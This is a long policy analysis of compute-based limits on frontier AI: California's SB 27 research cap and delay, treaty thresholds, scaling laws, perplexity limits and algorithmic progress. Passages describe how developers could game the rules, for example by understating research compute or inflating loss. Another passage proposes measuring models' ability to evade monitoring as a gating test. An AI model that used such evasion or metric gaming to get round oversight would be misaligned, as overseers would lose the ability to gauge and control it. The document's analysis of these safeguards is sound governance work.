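SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, uses compute in a way that none of the international proposals does. It would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to frontier research and development:

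research share = compute used for frontier research and development ÷ all the compute the company uses

The cap in SB 27 would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). Research and development includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. State Senator Josh Becker, who introduced the bill, says it would apply to the five fastest-moving companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

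The bill does not yet specify the percentage. If it were 40 percent, a company with a million H100s could use 400,000 of them for research. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 73 days, so the company could reach the strict threshold in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's plan while obeying the Californian cap. The cap makes a company go slower than it otherwise could, but does not limit the total number of chips it can use for research. If the company bought another million chips, it could use 800,000 for research.

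It would also affect some companies more than others. A company that already uses many of its chips to serve customers may have to change little, while a laboratory with hardly any customers would have to find other work for most of its chips or leave them idle. According to Mowshowitz, the pseudonymous AI commentator Roon supports other parts of the bill but has doubts about caps based on a fraction of compute, possibly partly for this reason.

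### The delay before a model can do research

The second restriction in SB 27 is a waiting period that starts when a company last changes a frontier model's weights. During this period, the company could not use the model to automate its own frontier research, or use the model's output to improve its designs and training methods. It could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The bill also leaves the length of this period blank.

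Under a three-month delay, a model finished on 1 May could answer customers' questions the next day but could not write training code for its successor until August. If the company adjusted the weights in June, the three months would start again. Lifland and colleagues think the delay would be most valuable when AI does nearly all the research, because each model could then build a better one within weeks, and the delay would keep the newest model out of that work. They expect the compute cap to have a stronger immediate effect, since it takes chips away from research.

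Both restrictions would start on 1 April 2027. From July, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways and require a minimum amount of compute for safety. It would review the cap and the delay every quarter. Companies would publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and on how they divide their compute between safety and other work.

The argument for the bill is that companies cannot slow down alone. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that companies skip basic safety practices because none will "risk falling behind". A limit on all the leading American developers removes much of that pressure, but not the pressure from developers abroad. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill could gain about a year for safety research and for negotiating something more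 durable, though they call this quite optimistic.

Mowshowitz also supports it, but writes that a year earlier he would have feared that officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively. That remains a serious objection, because the bill would let an emergency-management agency set the pace of a major industry, and the text does not yet include figures to guide the agency.

### Ways around the cap and the delay

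Sacks thinks a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is too low, whereas Lifland and colleagues think it is too high for SB 27's purpose. Smaller models are exempt from the delay, and perhaps from the cap. With 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, a company could use its latest methods to train a model of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days, then immediately use it for research. Lifland and colleagues believe this model could probably outperform the larger but older ones that a delay of several months would allow. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. The exemption looks like the bill's most damaging flaw, because it would reward a company for doing what the delay is meant to prevent.

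The $1 billion test has a similar problem because it counts only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company might escape the definition by shifting enough work to smaller models. It might also leave research to start-ups, which could use its newest model without any delay, and then buy the results from them. In that case, the exemption for small firms that Sacks wants works against the purpose of the law.

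The share is easy to manipulate, because the bill counts operations and lets each company choose how to measure them. Suppose a company uses half its H100s for research in 16-bit arithmetic and half to serve customers in 8-bit, which runs twice as fast. At equal utilisation, research uses half the chips but accounts for only a third of the operations, so the company could report 33 percent without reallocating any chips.

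Outsiders would struggle to check the report in any case, because chip records do not show whether an AI agent is writing training code for its owner or a website for a customer. The bill does not require independent verification of the reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator would have no power to audit before then. The maximum fine per day of violation would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too.

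The bill may come too late even if legislators fix all these problems. The session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, and a Californian law passed that year would normally take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when an AI will surpass the best human researchers is May 2027, one month after the cap would start. His colleagues' estimates fall later that year. Expecting slower progress weakens both the concern about timing and the case for such an intrusive law.

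Congress could also override part of SB 27. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent verification or incident reporting. That would probably block SB 27's monthly reports. A cap on research compute is not among those duties and might survive, but California would then have hardly any way to check whether companies were obeying it.

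## Choosing where to put the lines

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Treaty drafters still have to set a threshold before anyone trains such a model, because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists.

### Why scaling laws do not give the answer

Developers can forecast one thing fairly reliably before a run. That is the model's loss, its average error in predicting text. The calculation uses the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next:

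loss = −ln(probability of the correct token), averaged over many tokens

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula to several hundred training runs. It predicts the loss from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is the unpredictability of text itself, which no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. With 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio the researchers recommended, the formula gives these results:

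| Training compute | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 2.15 | 12% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.92 | 15% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.80 | 16% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.77 | 17% |

The typical probability rises from 15 to 17 percent as compute rises a thousandfold, from the MIRI draft's strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP to Aguirre's threshold of 10²⁷. The forecast does not show when a model becomes able to design a pathogen or improve its own training code, though it may well be accurate.

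The Machine Intelligence Research Institute discusses two ways of connecting loss with real abilities. One is to ask how much of a model's writing an expert would have to read to tell it apart from a human's. The other is to look for a correlation between loss and scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods of the second kind. Some predict an AI agent's score directly from its training compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as the common factor behind many test scores, and use that to predict the score on a particular test.

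Even an excellent forecast of this kind only predicts a test score. A regulator would still have to know which score indicates that a model can automate research, and inferring real-world ability from test scores is notoriously hard.

Scaling laws also assume that training methods and data quality stay the same. Both are now improving quickly, so a law fitted to last year's models does not predict what next year's run of the same size will produce. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible during a halt that actually froze both.

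### The reasons for 10²⁴ and for 10²⁷

MIRI acknowledges that its strict threshold is a gamble. Governments that adopted it would be betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts. They would also be betting that 10²² FLOP is too little even with a much better method developed in secret, because inspectors do not check the methods used in runs smaller than that.

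MIRI chose a low threshold because it thinks the danger may be near. It thinks AI could plausibly do frontier AI research on its own within a couple of years, and cites OpenAI's plan to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This ability worries MIRI more than most because the whole agreement depends on a ban on research, which governments would struggle to verify if many people had a model that could do research.

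One test of any threshold is to compare it with the compute developers have already used to train models. According to Epoch AI, which keeps the most widely used database of training compute, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of MIRI's 10²⁴ | Share of Aguirre's 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (open, 2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 0.3% |
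| gpt-oss-120B (open, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open, 2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40 | 4% |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10²⁶ | Below 100 | Below 10% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 50% |

The last row is the best argument against MIRI's level. xAI used 500 times the proposed limit and did not get a superintelligence, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is very unlikely to produce one with the methods of 2025. The margin allows for better methods, which reduce the compute needed about threefold a year, according to an older estimate that MIRI cites. At that rate, they would use up a factor of 500 in five to six years. That margin seems generous for the start of an agreement but rather small for a halt lasting decades, unless the ban on research works.

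The comparison with driving through fog is a good reason to stop well short of the frontier, but it would support 10²³ or 10²⁵ about as well as 10²⁴. MIRI says it is not attached to its numbers, and that negotiators should give the question much more thought than MIRI has.

Aguirre argues from experience and set his cap above the compute that any developer had used for a training run by March 2025. It is hard to tell whether any run has since exceeded the cap, because companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs had kept to that trend after Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, one would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of that year. No run of that size is publicly known. Anthropic's statement suggests that one leading developer has kept improving its models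 while using far less compute than the trend implies.

Frontier training runs may soon exceed the cap. In the forum thread that backslashN started about Anthropic's statement, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses from hardware and prices that the company's next very large pre-training run, now due in January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the guess is right, the cap would forbid a run that Anthropic plans to begin within weeks.

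Some models may already be closer to the cap under Aguirre's counting method, which includes the compute behind any AI-written training data. A developer that trained a new model on unedited text from Grok 4 would have used half the allowance before training began.

Arguing from experience also has a weakness. The absence of a catastrophe at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is evidence about the methods xAI used to train Grok 4. A run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028 would be legal under the cap, and after three more years of improvements in methods and data, it could produce a very different model from a Grok 4 trained with nearly twice the compute.

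The choice of threshold depends heavily on beliefs about how much compute a superintelligence would need, and nobody can check those beliefs. Suppose someone thinks that, with the methods of the next few years, a superintelligence will take between 10²⁴ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and considers each power of ten in that range equally likely. A strict threshold of 10²⁵ then has a one-in-six chance of permitting a superintelligence, and one of 10²⁷ has an even chance. Someone else is just as unsure but puts the range between 10²⁷ and 10³³. On that view, Aguirre's cap carries no risk of permitting a superintelligence, and MIRI's threshold forbids a further thousandfold range of compute without reducing the risk. Existing models are some evidence for the higher range, but they do not settle the matter, because both ranges concern methods that people have yet to invent.

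### What a low or high strict line costs

A low threshold prevents useful models from being built, and MIRI accepts that setting it too low would waste a huge amount of value. People could keep using the models they already have, which makes the loss smaller than it first appears. But they would lose every later general model that needs more compute than the threshold allows, along with whatever it might have done for medicine or science. The value of those models depends on how quickly they would have arrived and how good they would have been, which is about as uncertain as the danger.

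This table gives an idea of what each level buys, using the rental prices and the standard formula from earlier:

| Training compute | Chip rental | Example of a run this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | $13,000 | 1 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens |
| 10²³ FLOP | $126,000 | 8 billion parameters, 2.1 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.3 million | 30 billion parameters, 5.6 trillion tokens |
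| 10²⁵ FLOP | $13 million | 100 billion parameters, 17 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $126 million | 400 billion parameters, 42 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.3 billion | 1 trillion parameters, 167 trillion tokens |

The cost of a training run also affects enforcement. A prohibition at 10²⁷ FLOP binds only the handful of companies and governments that can afford such a run, while one at 10²⁴ also binds many thousands of firms and a fair number of rich individuals. Smaller runs are also harder to detect. MIRI points out that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000, though it gave this consideration little weight.

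If governments set the line too low, they can raise it after a year and lose only a year of progress, but if they set it too high, they may not get to correct the mistake. This asymmetry is the core of the precautionary case. It seems sound, but it assumes that governments would raise a line that proved too strict. Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent, since several countries kept restrictive rules for decades after engineers had made reactors much safer. The argument also assumes that governments would agree to a low line. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that the United States and China both accept would do more good than a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP that neither accepts.

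### Where regulation should begin

The regulated line can be lower than the strict one because a developer whose model is wrongly covered faces only paperwork and delay. A low line also catches models that are unusually capable for their size. But the number of developers affected grows very quickly as the line comes down.

Epoch AI counted two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023. Scher and colleagues put the total above 10²⁴ FLOP at 50 to 100 by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. These counts cover notable models. Nobody has a good count of the runs just above 10²² FLOP, where the MIRI draft starts to require approval, but there must be far more of them, because a run of that size costs about as much as a used car.

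MIRI set the level high enough that hobbyists and ordinary computer users would not cross it by accident, but a university laboratory would often cross it deliberately. For example, a research group might compare five ways of cleaning training data by training a one-billion-parameter model on each version. With two trillion tokens per model, each run would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and cost about $15,000. Under the MIRI draft, the group would need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors for an experiment that any large company would consider trivial. If the line were 10²³ FLOP, the group would not need consent, and the inspectors would have much more time for each run above the line.

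A high regulated line exempts such groups, but it also exempts efficient developers. Most of the Claude models of 2026 are below California's line of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic's models were below it in 2025 as well. The business professor Ethan Mollick reports on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, all spent on renting chips at the price used here, it would buy about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European line of 10²⁵ but below California's.

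A line between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP seems about right for requiring registration and reporting, as long as better methods do not allow dangerous models to be trained with less compute than that. A treaty that prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP has to set the regulated line lower.

### What the width of the band does

The strict threshold is 100 times the regulated one in the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan, and 1,000 times in Miotti's treaty. None of these plans explains its ratio, though the ratio has several practical effects.

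A wide band gives regulators time. A developer whose largest run grew fivefold a year would take nearly three years to cross a hundredfold band and over four years to cross a thousandfold one. In that time inspectors would see several generations of progressively larger models. If models near the middle of the band proved alarming, governments could lower the strict threshold before anyone reached it. With a band only three times wide, a developer could go from unregulated to prohibited in a single step, without regulators seeing any model in between.

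A hundredfold band between the licensing and prohibition thresholds also protects against miscounting. The compute total for one distilled model can differ by a factor of fifty depending on which computation is counted, but an honest developer who gets this wrong will usually end up with a run that needed approval rather than one that was banned.

The protection against secret methods matters most for MIRI's purposes. Inspectors check the training techniques in every run within the band, so someone using a forbidden technique would have to stay below 10²² FLOP to avoid inspection. To match a model at the strict threshold, the technique would then need to be about 100 times as efficient as the approved ones. If the regulated line were 10²³ FLOP, ten times would be enough. This is the best reason for MIRI's low regulated line, but governments have to weigh it against the burden on the university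 group. They could reduce that burden without narrowing the band, for example by approving a laboratory's standard methods once a year and requiring only a short notice for each run.

### How well compute tracks capability

All of this assumes that models with more compute are generally more capable. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, challenged that assumption in a 2024 essay. She argued that the compute thresholds governments had adopted were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing. She also thought policymakers overestimated how well anyone can predict which skills emerge at which scale. MIRI cites her on the loose connection between compute and capability, the unclear effects of post-training and the difficulty of counting FLOP, but still wants compute thresholds.

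Heim and Koessler answer this kind of criticism by saying that compute is only a first filter. That is a fair defence of the European rule, but not of a strict threshold.

Newer evidence mostly supports Hooker. GPT-4.5 had much more pre-training than GPT-4o, but it disappointed OpenAI. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 allow a similar comparison among OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o gets 127 on an overall capability score that Anthropic uses. More pre-training added 10 points, bringing GPT-4.5 to 137, while reasoning training added 22, bringing o3 to 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that o3's pre-training loss is about the same as GPT-4o's.

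Epoch AI had already concluded that, at the leading companies, an additional unit of compute probably improves a model more when used for reasoning training than for pre-training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that governments in the United States, Europe, Britain and China were writing rules on the assumption that more capable AI comes from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

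This evidence is a problem for measures that count only pre-training compute. It is less of a problem for a limit on total training compute, which also counts reinforcement learning. But total compute does not rank models well by capability either. Anthropic says that some of its models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, at most a fifth of the compute xAI had used for Grok 4 the year before.

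Existing lists of large models may also make the correlation look stronger than it is. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI searched for those that scored at least as well as models known to be that large, and then estimated their compute. This is a sensible way to find undisclosed models, but it could easily miss very large models with poor scores, which would weaken the correlation.

Compute is probably a reliable guide to which of two models is more capable only when the gap in compute is large. No known method makes a model trained with 10²² FLOP as capable as one trained with 10²⁶, so a regulator can safely ignore most small models. When the gap is less than a factor of about ten, the methods used matter at least as much as the compute. A threshold at the frontier, like California's, can't tolerate errors of that size, but MIRI's strict threshold is far enough below the frontier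 that it can.

MIRI adds that compute should track capability better under its agreement than it does now, because the agreement restricts research into algorithms and, to some extent, improvements in data. If these restrictions worked, Hooker's criticism would be much weaker under the agreement. It would still apply to all current laws, since none of them slows research.

### Thresholds on companies

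In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the largest AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. Many of the risks come from what a company does as a whole, including how it guards its model weights and what it does with models it never releases. A rule that applies to the company covers these risks, and it does not become obsolete when developers learn to do more with a smaller training run.

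Spending is the natural way to decide which companies to cover, and the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 27 both use it alongside compute. A spending test exempts almost all universities and small firms. It also stays useful longer than a FLOP threshold, because a company that trains its models more cheaply usually spends the savings on more research.

Governments could conceivably limit how much a company spends on AI, but this would make little sense as a strict threshold, because a company well below the limit could still put its whole budget into one dangerous run. A covert state project publishes no accounts, and its costs may be unclear even to its own government, but inspectors can count its chips if they can find it. Thresholds on companies therefore suit domestic duties such as audits and security rules, where the government already knows who the developers are.

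### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that would take better methods into account automatically. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of AI models comes mainly from training them to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Developers should therefore compare how well their models predict text they have not seen. Perplexity is the loss in another form:

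perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published OpenAI's results, although they show competitors where the company stands. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, explains that the results cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change comes from how OpenAI measured perplexity, and the company acknowledges that its test set is small.

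Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the main passage of the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects major new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity on that code reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he says he does not know what they will be. Developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

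An advantage of limiting perplexity instead of FLOP is that the limit accounts for more efficient training. Suppose a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute. A developer who adopts it can train a much better model than before while staying under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the limit were instead the perplexity that used to take 10²⁶ FLOP to reach, the developer would have to stop at 10²⁵. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus of METR, who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A developer can also track the loss throughout a run and stop on reaching the limit.

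Loss per token can't be compared directly between companies, because their models split text differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 910. A model that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens has a loss per token of 0.70, while one that splits it into 1,800 has a loss per token of 0.51 and appears to be far past Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes this distortion. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could easily produce a shared test set for all the companies.

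Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises them.

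His main objection is that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a falling limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 is more capable. Similarly, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would fail to prevent. Among open reasoning models whose pre-trained versions had the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast (plausible range 35 to 75 percent) as it did at the frontier of open models. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if a cap left companies with no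 other way to improve their models.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a model trained never to write the letter Z would give zero probability to every token that contains one. Its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but there are subtler ones, and some training changes that raise the loss also have legitimate purposes. Compute is harder to understate because it measures work the chips have actually done.

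The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a perplexity limit could make models less safe at a given level of ability. The MIRI draft's separate limit on post-training is meant to prevent this shift, and a perplexity limit would need something similar alongside it.

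Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit prevented them from using. If a company then broke the limit, or governments relaxed it, capability could jump. A thief could also take the unused methods to a developer outside the agreement. They still support even the simple version of Pachocki's proposal, because it would gain time and create a standard that others could extend. This conclusion seems right for an agreement among companies.

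Rival governments such as the United States and China would find checks on perplexity much harder to accept than checks on compute. An inspector can check compute from chip records without access to the model. To check perplexity, the inspector has to run the model on a secret test set and make sure that nobody has tampered with the model or the test set.

A perplexity limit, like a FLOP limit, requires guessing which capabilities will appear at which level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, said that nobody had predicted where on the vertical axis of OpenAI's chart particular capabilities would appear.

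### Measuring the last model before training the next

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but they require a finished model. They are also unreliable, partly because, as MIRI points out, testers may not elicit the model's best performance and hardly anyone tests how it behaves in combination with other AIs.

Testing requires a finished model, but that matters less if the results decide what happens to the next one. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan suggests tracking three things alongside pre-training loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company can measure each of these on the models it already has. If its current model can often evade monitoring, that is a good reason to refuse permission for a larger one, whatever the planned FLOP.

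This works only if capability rises gradually from one model to the next, and MIRI doubts that anyone can count on that. A gradual rise is more likely when each increase in compute is small, so a regulator that relied on such tests would still need a FLOP limit to control the size of the increase. A treaty might, for example, allow each new run to use at most three times the compute of the largest model that had passed. Even then, a new training method could make capability rise much more than compute.

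## How algorithmic progress erodes the lines and how they are revised

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that it does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Developers had learned to get better performance from each operation. A fixed FLOP limit doesn't account for such gains, so the models it permits become stronger every year.

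Some of the gains come from better algorithms. Sparse models like DeepSeek-V3 get about twice as much from each operation as dense ones. Better data helps too. Developers remove duplicated web pages, select text that suits the tasks they care about, and use stronger models to write more of it. Researchers usually call all of this algorithmic progress and measure it as a multiplier:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

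If this year's methods are three times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year ago.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho's team fitted a variant of the formula for loss in which each parameter and each training token counts for more over time. They found that the pre-training compute required for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, halving roughly every eight months. The method leaves out post-training and falsely assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time.

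Ho and colleagues returned to the question in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using a capability score that combines several tests. Their main method gave an estimate of sixfold a year, but it infers the effect of compute from only 12 models, all versions of Llama. Two alternative methods gave tenfold and twentyfold.

When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained its thresholds, it mentioned a forthcoming analysis with a much faster trend. That analysis, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, appeared in December 2025. For each of a series of capability levels, it finds the models that successively set new lows for the training compute used to reach that level, and draws a line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average.

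Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given performance would fall 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes so many more tokens per answer that it costs more to run, so part of the compute saved in training is used for inference instead.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result varies with the capability level, from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The commenter also noted that developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them for the tests. Both are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, though the commenter agreed that threefold a year is too low.

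| Source | Yearly fall in compute for a given capability | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, best guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than going first, because developers can copy known methods and distil the leading model. They could still distil existing models under an agreement that leaves those models in use. The fast rates are therefore the right ones for judging how soon a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match today's frontier. The slower rates are probably a better guide to progress beyond the frontier, where developers have nothing to copy.

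A yearly average also hides large differences between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that one developer may need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. The same legal limit could therefore let one company train a much stronger model than another.

### Falling prices are a separate trend

The price of AI falls faster than the compute requirement, because chips get cheaper and companies compete. OpenAI has estimated that the price of a given level of intelligence falls 40-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a more careful analysis by Gundlach and others, who looked only at open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and attributed about a threefold fall per year to better algorithms.

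Cheaper chips let more people afford a training run of a given size, but they do not erode a FLOP limit, because the run takes the same number of operations on any chip. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year. Combined with algorithmic progress that cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, this reduces the cost of that capability 4.5-fold each year, or about 91-fold over three years. A model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP and $126 million to train would then cost about $1.4 million. It would still take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the MIRI draft would still prohibit it.

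### What happens to a fixed limit

The compute that would be needed today to match a future run at the limit is

equivalent today = limit × (yearly efficiency gain)^years

For MIRI's strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, this gives:

| Years from now | At threefold a year | At tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ |

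If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the largest run allowed under the strictest proposed cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, would in three years match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, about two-thirds of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. After 6.3 years it would match a run at the loosest proposed cap, Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP. Closing this thousandfold gap would take three years if efficiency grew tenfold a year, and 2.3 years at MIRI's best guess of twentyfold.

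Much of this erosion could happen before an agreement starts. MIRI expects a delay of one to two years. By then, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow training equivalent to what takes 3 to 9 times as much compute today if algorithmic efficiency improves at the slow rate of threefold a year, or 10 to 100 times as much if it improves tenfold a year.

The limit on unmonitored hardware erodes in the same way. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, governments would have to cut the number of H100s that anyone may own without monitoring from 16 to about five after one year, and to less than one after three, to keep the same protection. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, classes algorithmic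 progress as almost impossible to reverse.

These calculations assume a steady rate of progress, but AI systems that do AI research could speed it up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models when such a process would sustain itself without more chips or more human researchers. Both the share of research tasks that AI can do and its efficiency, meaning the amount of research it does per unit of compute, have to improve fast enough. The paper estimates a return on research effort for each, which has to exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 for the share of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress sustains itself in 49 percent of the simulations. This share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for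 training and experiments, which would make self-sustaining progress less likely.

### Whether the gains depend on large runs

A cap on compute might itself slow the erosion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and found that together these raised efficiency only about eightfold. Adding published estimates for the innovations they had not tested still left the total below a hundredfold.

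They then compared two network designs at several sizes: the transformer, which underlies current language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. When they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. Most of it came from the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Developers could not fully exploit ideas that need large runs, and might never notice them because they can look unimpressive in small tests.

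The dependence of these gains on scale mainly protects against people with a few ordinary computers. It does less to protect the proposed thresholds. The 3,360-fold gain applies at roughly the level where MIRI's regulated band begins, so a run inside the band is already large enough to benefit from the innovations. The evidence for this dependence is also thin, since the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters and the extrapolation spans several powers of ten.

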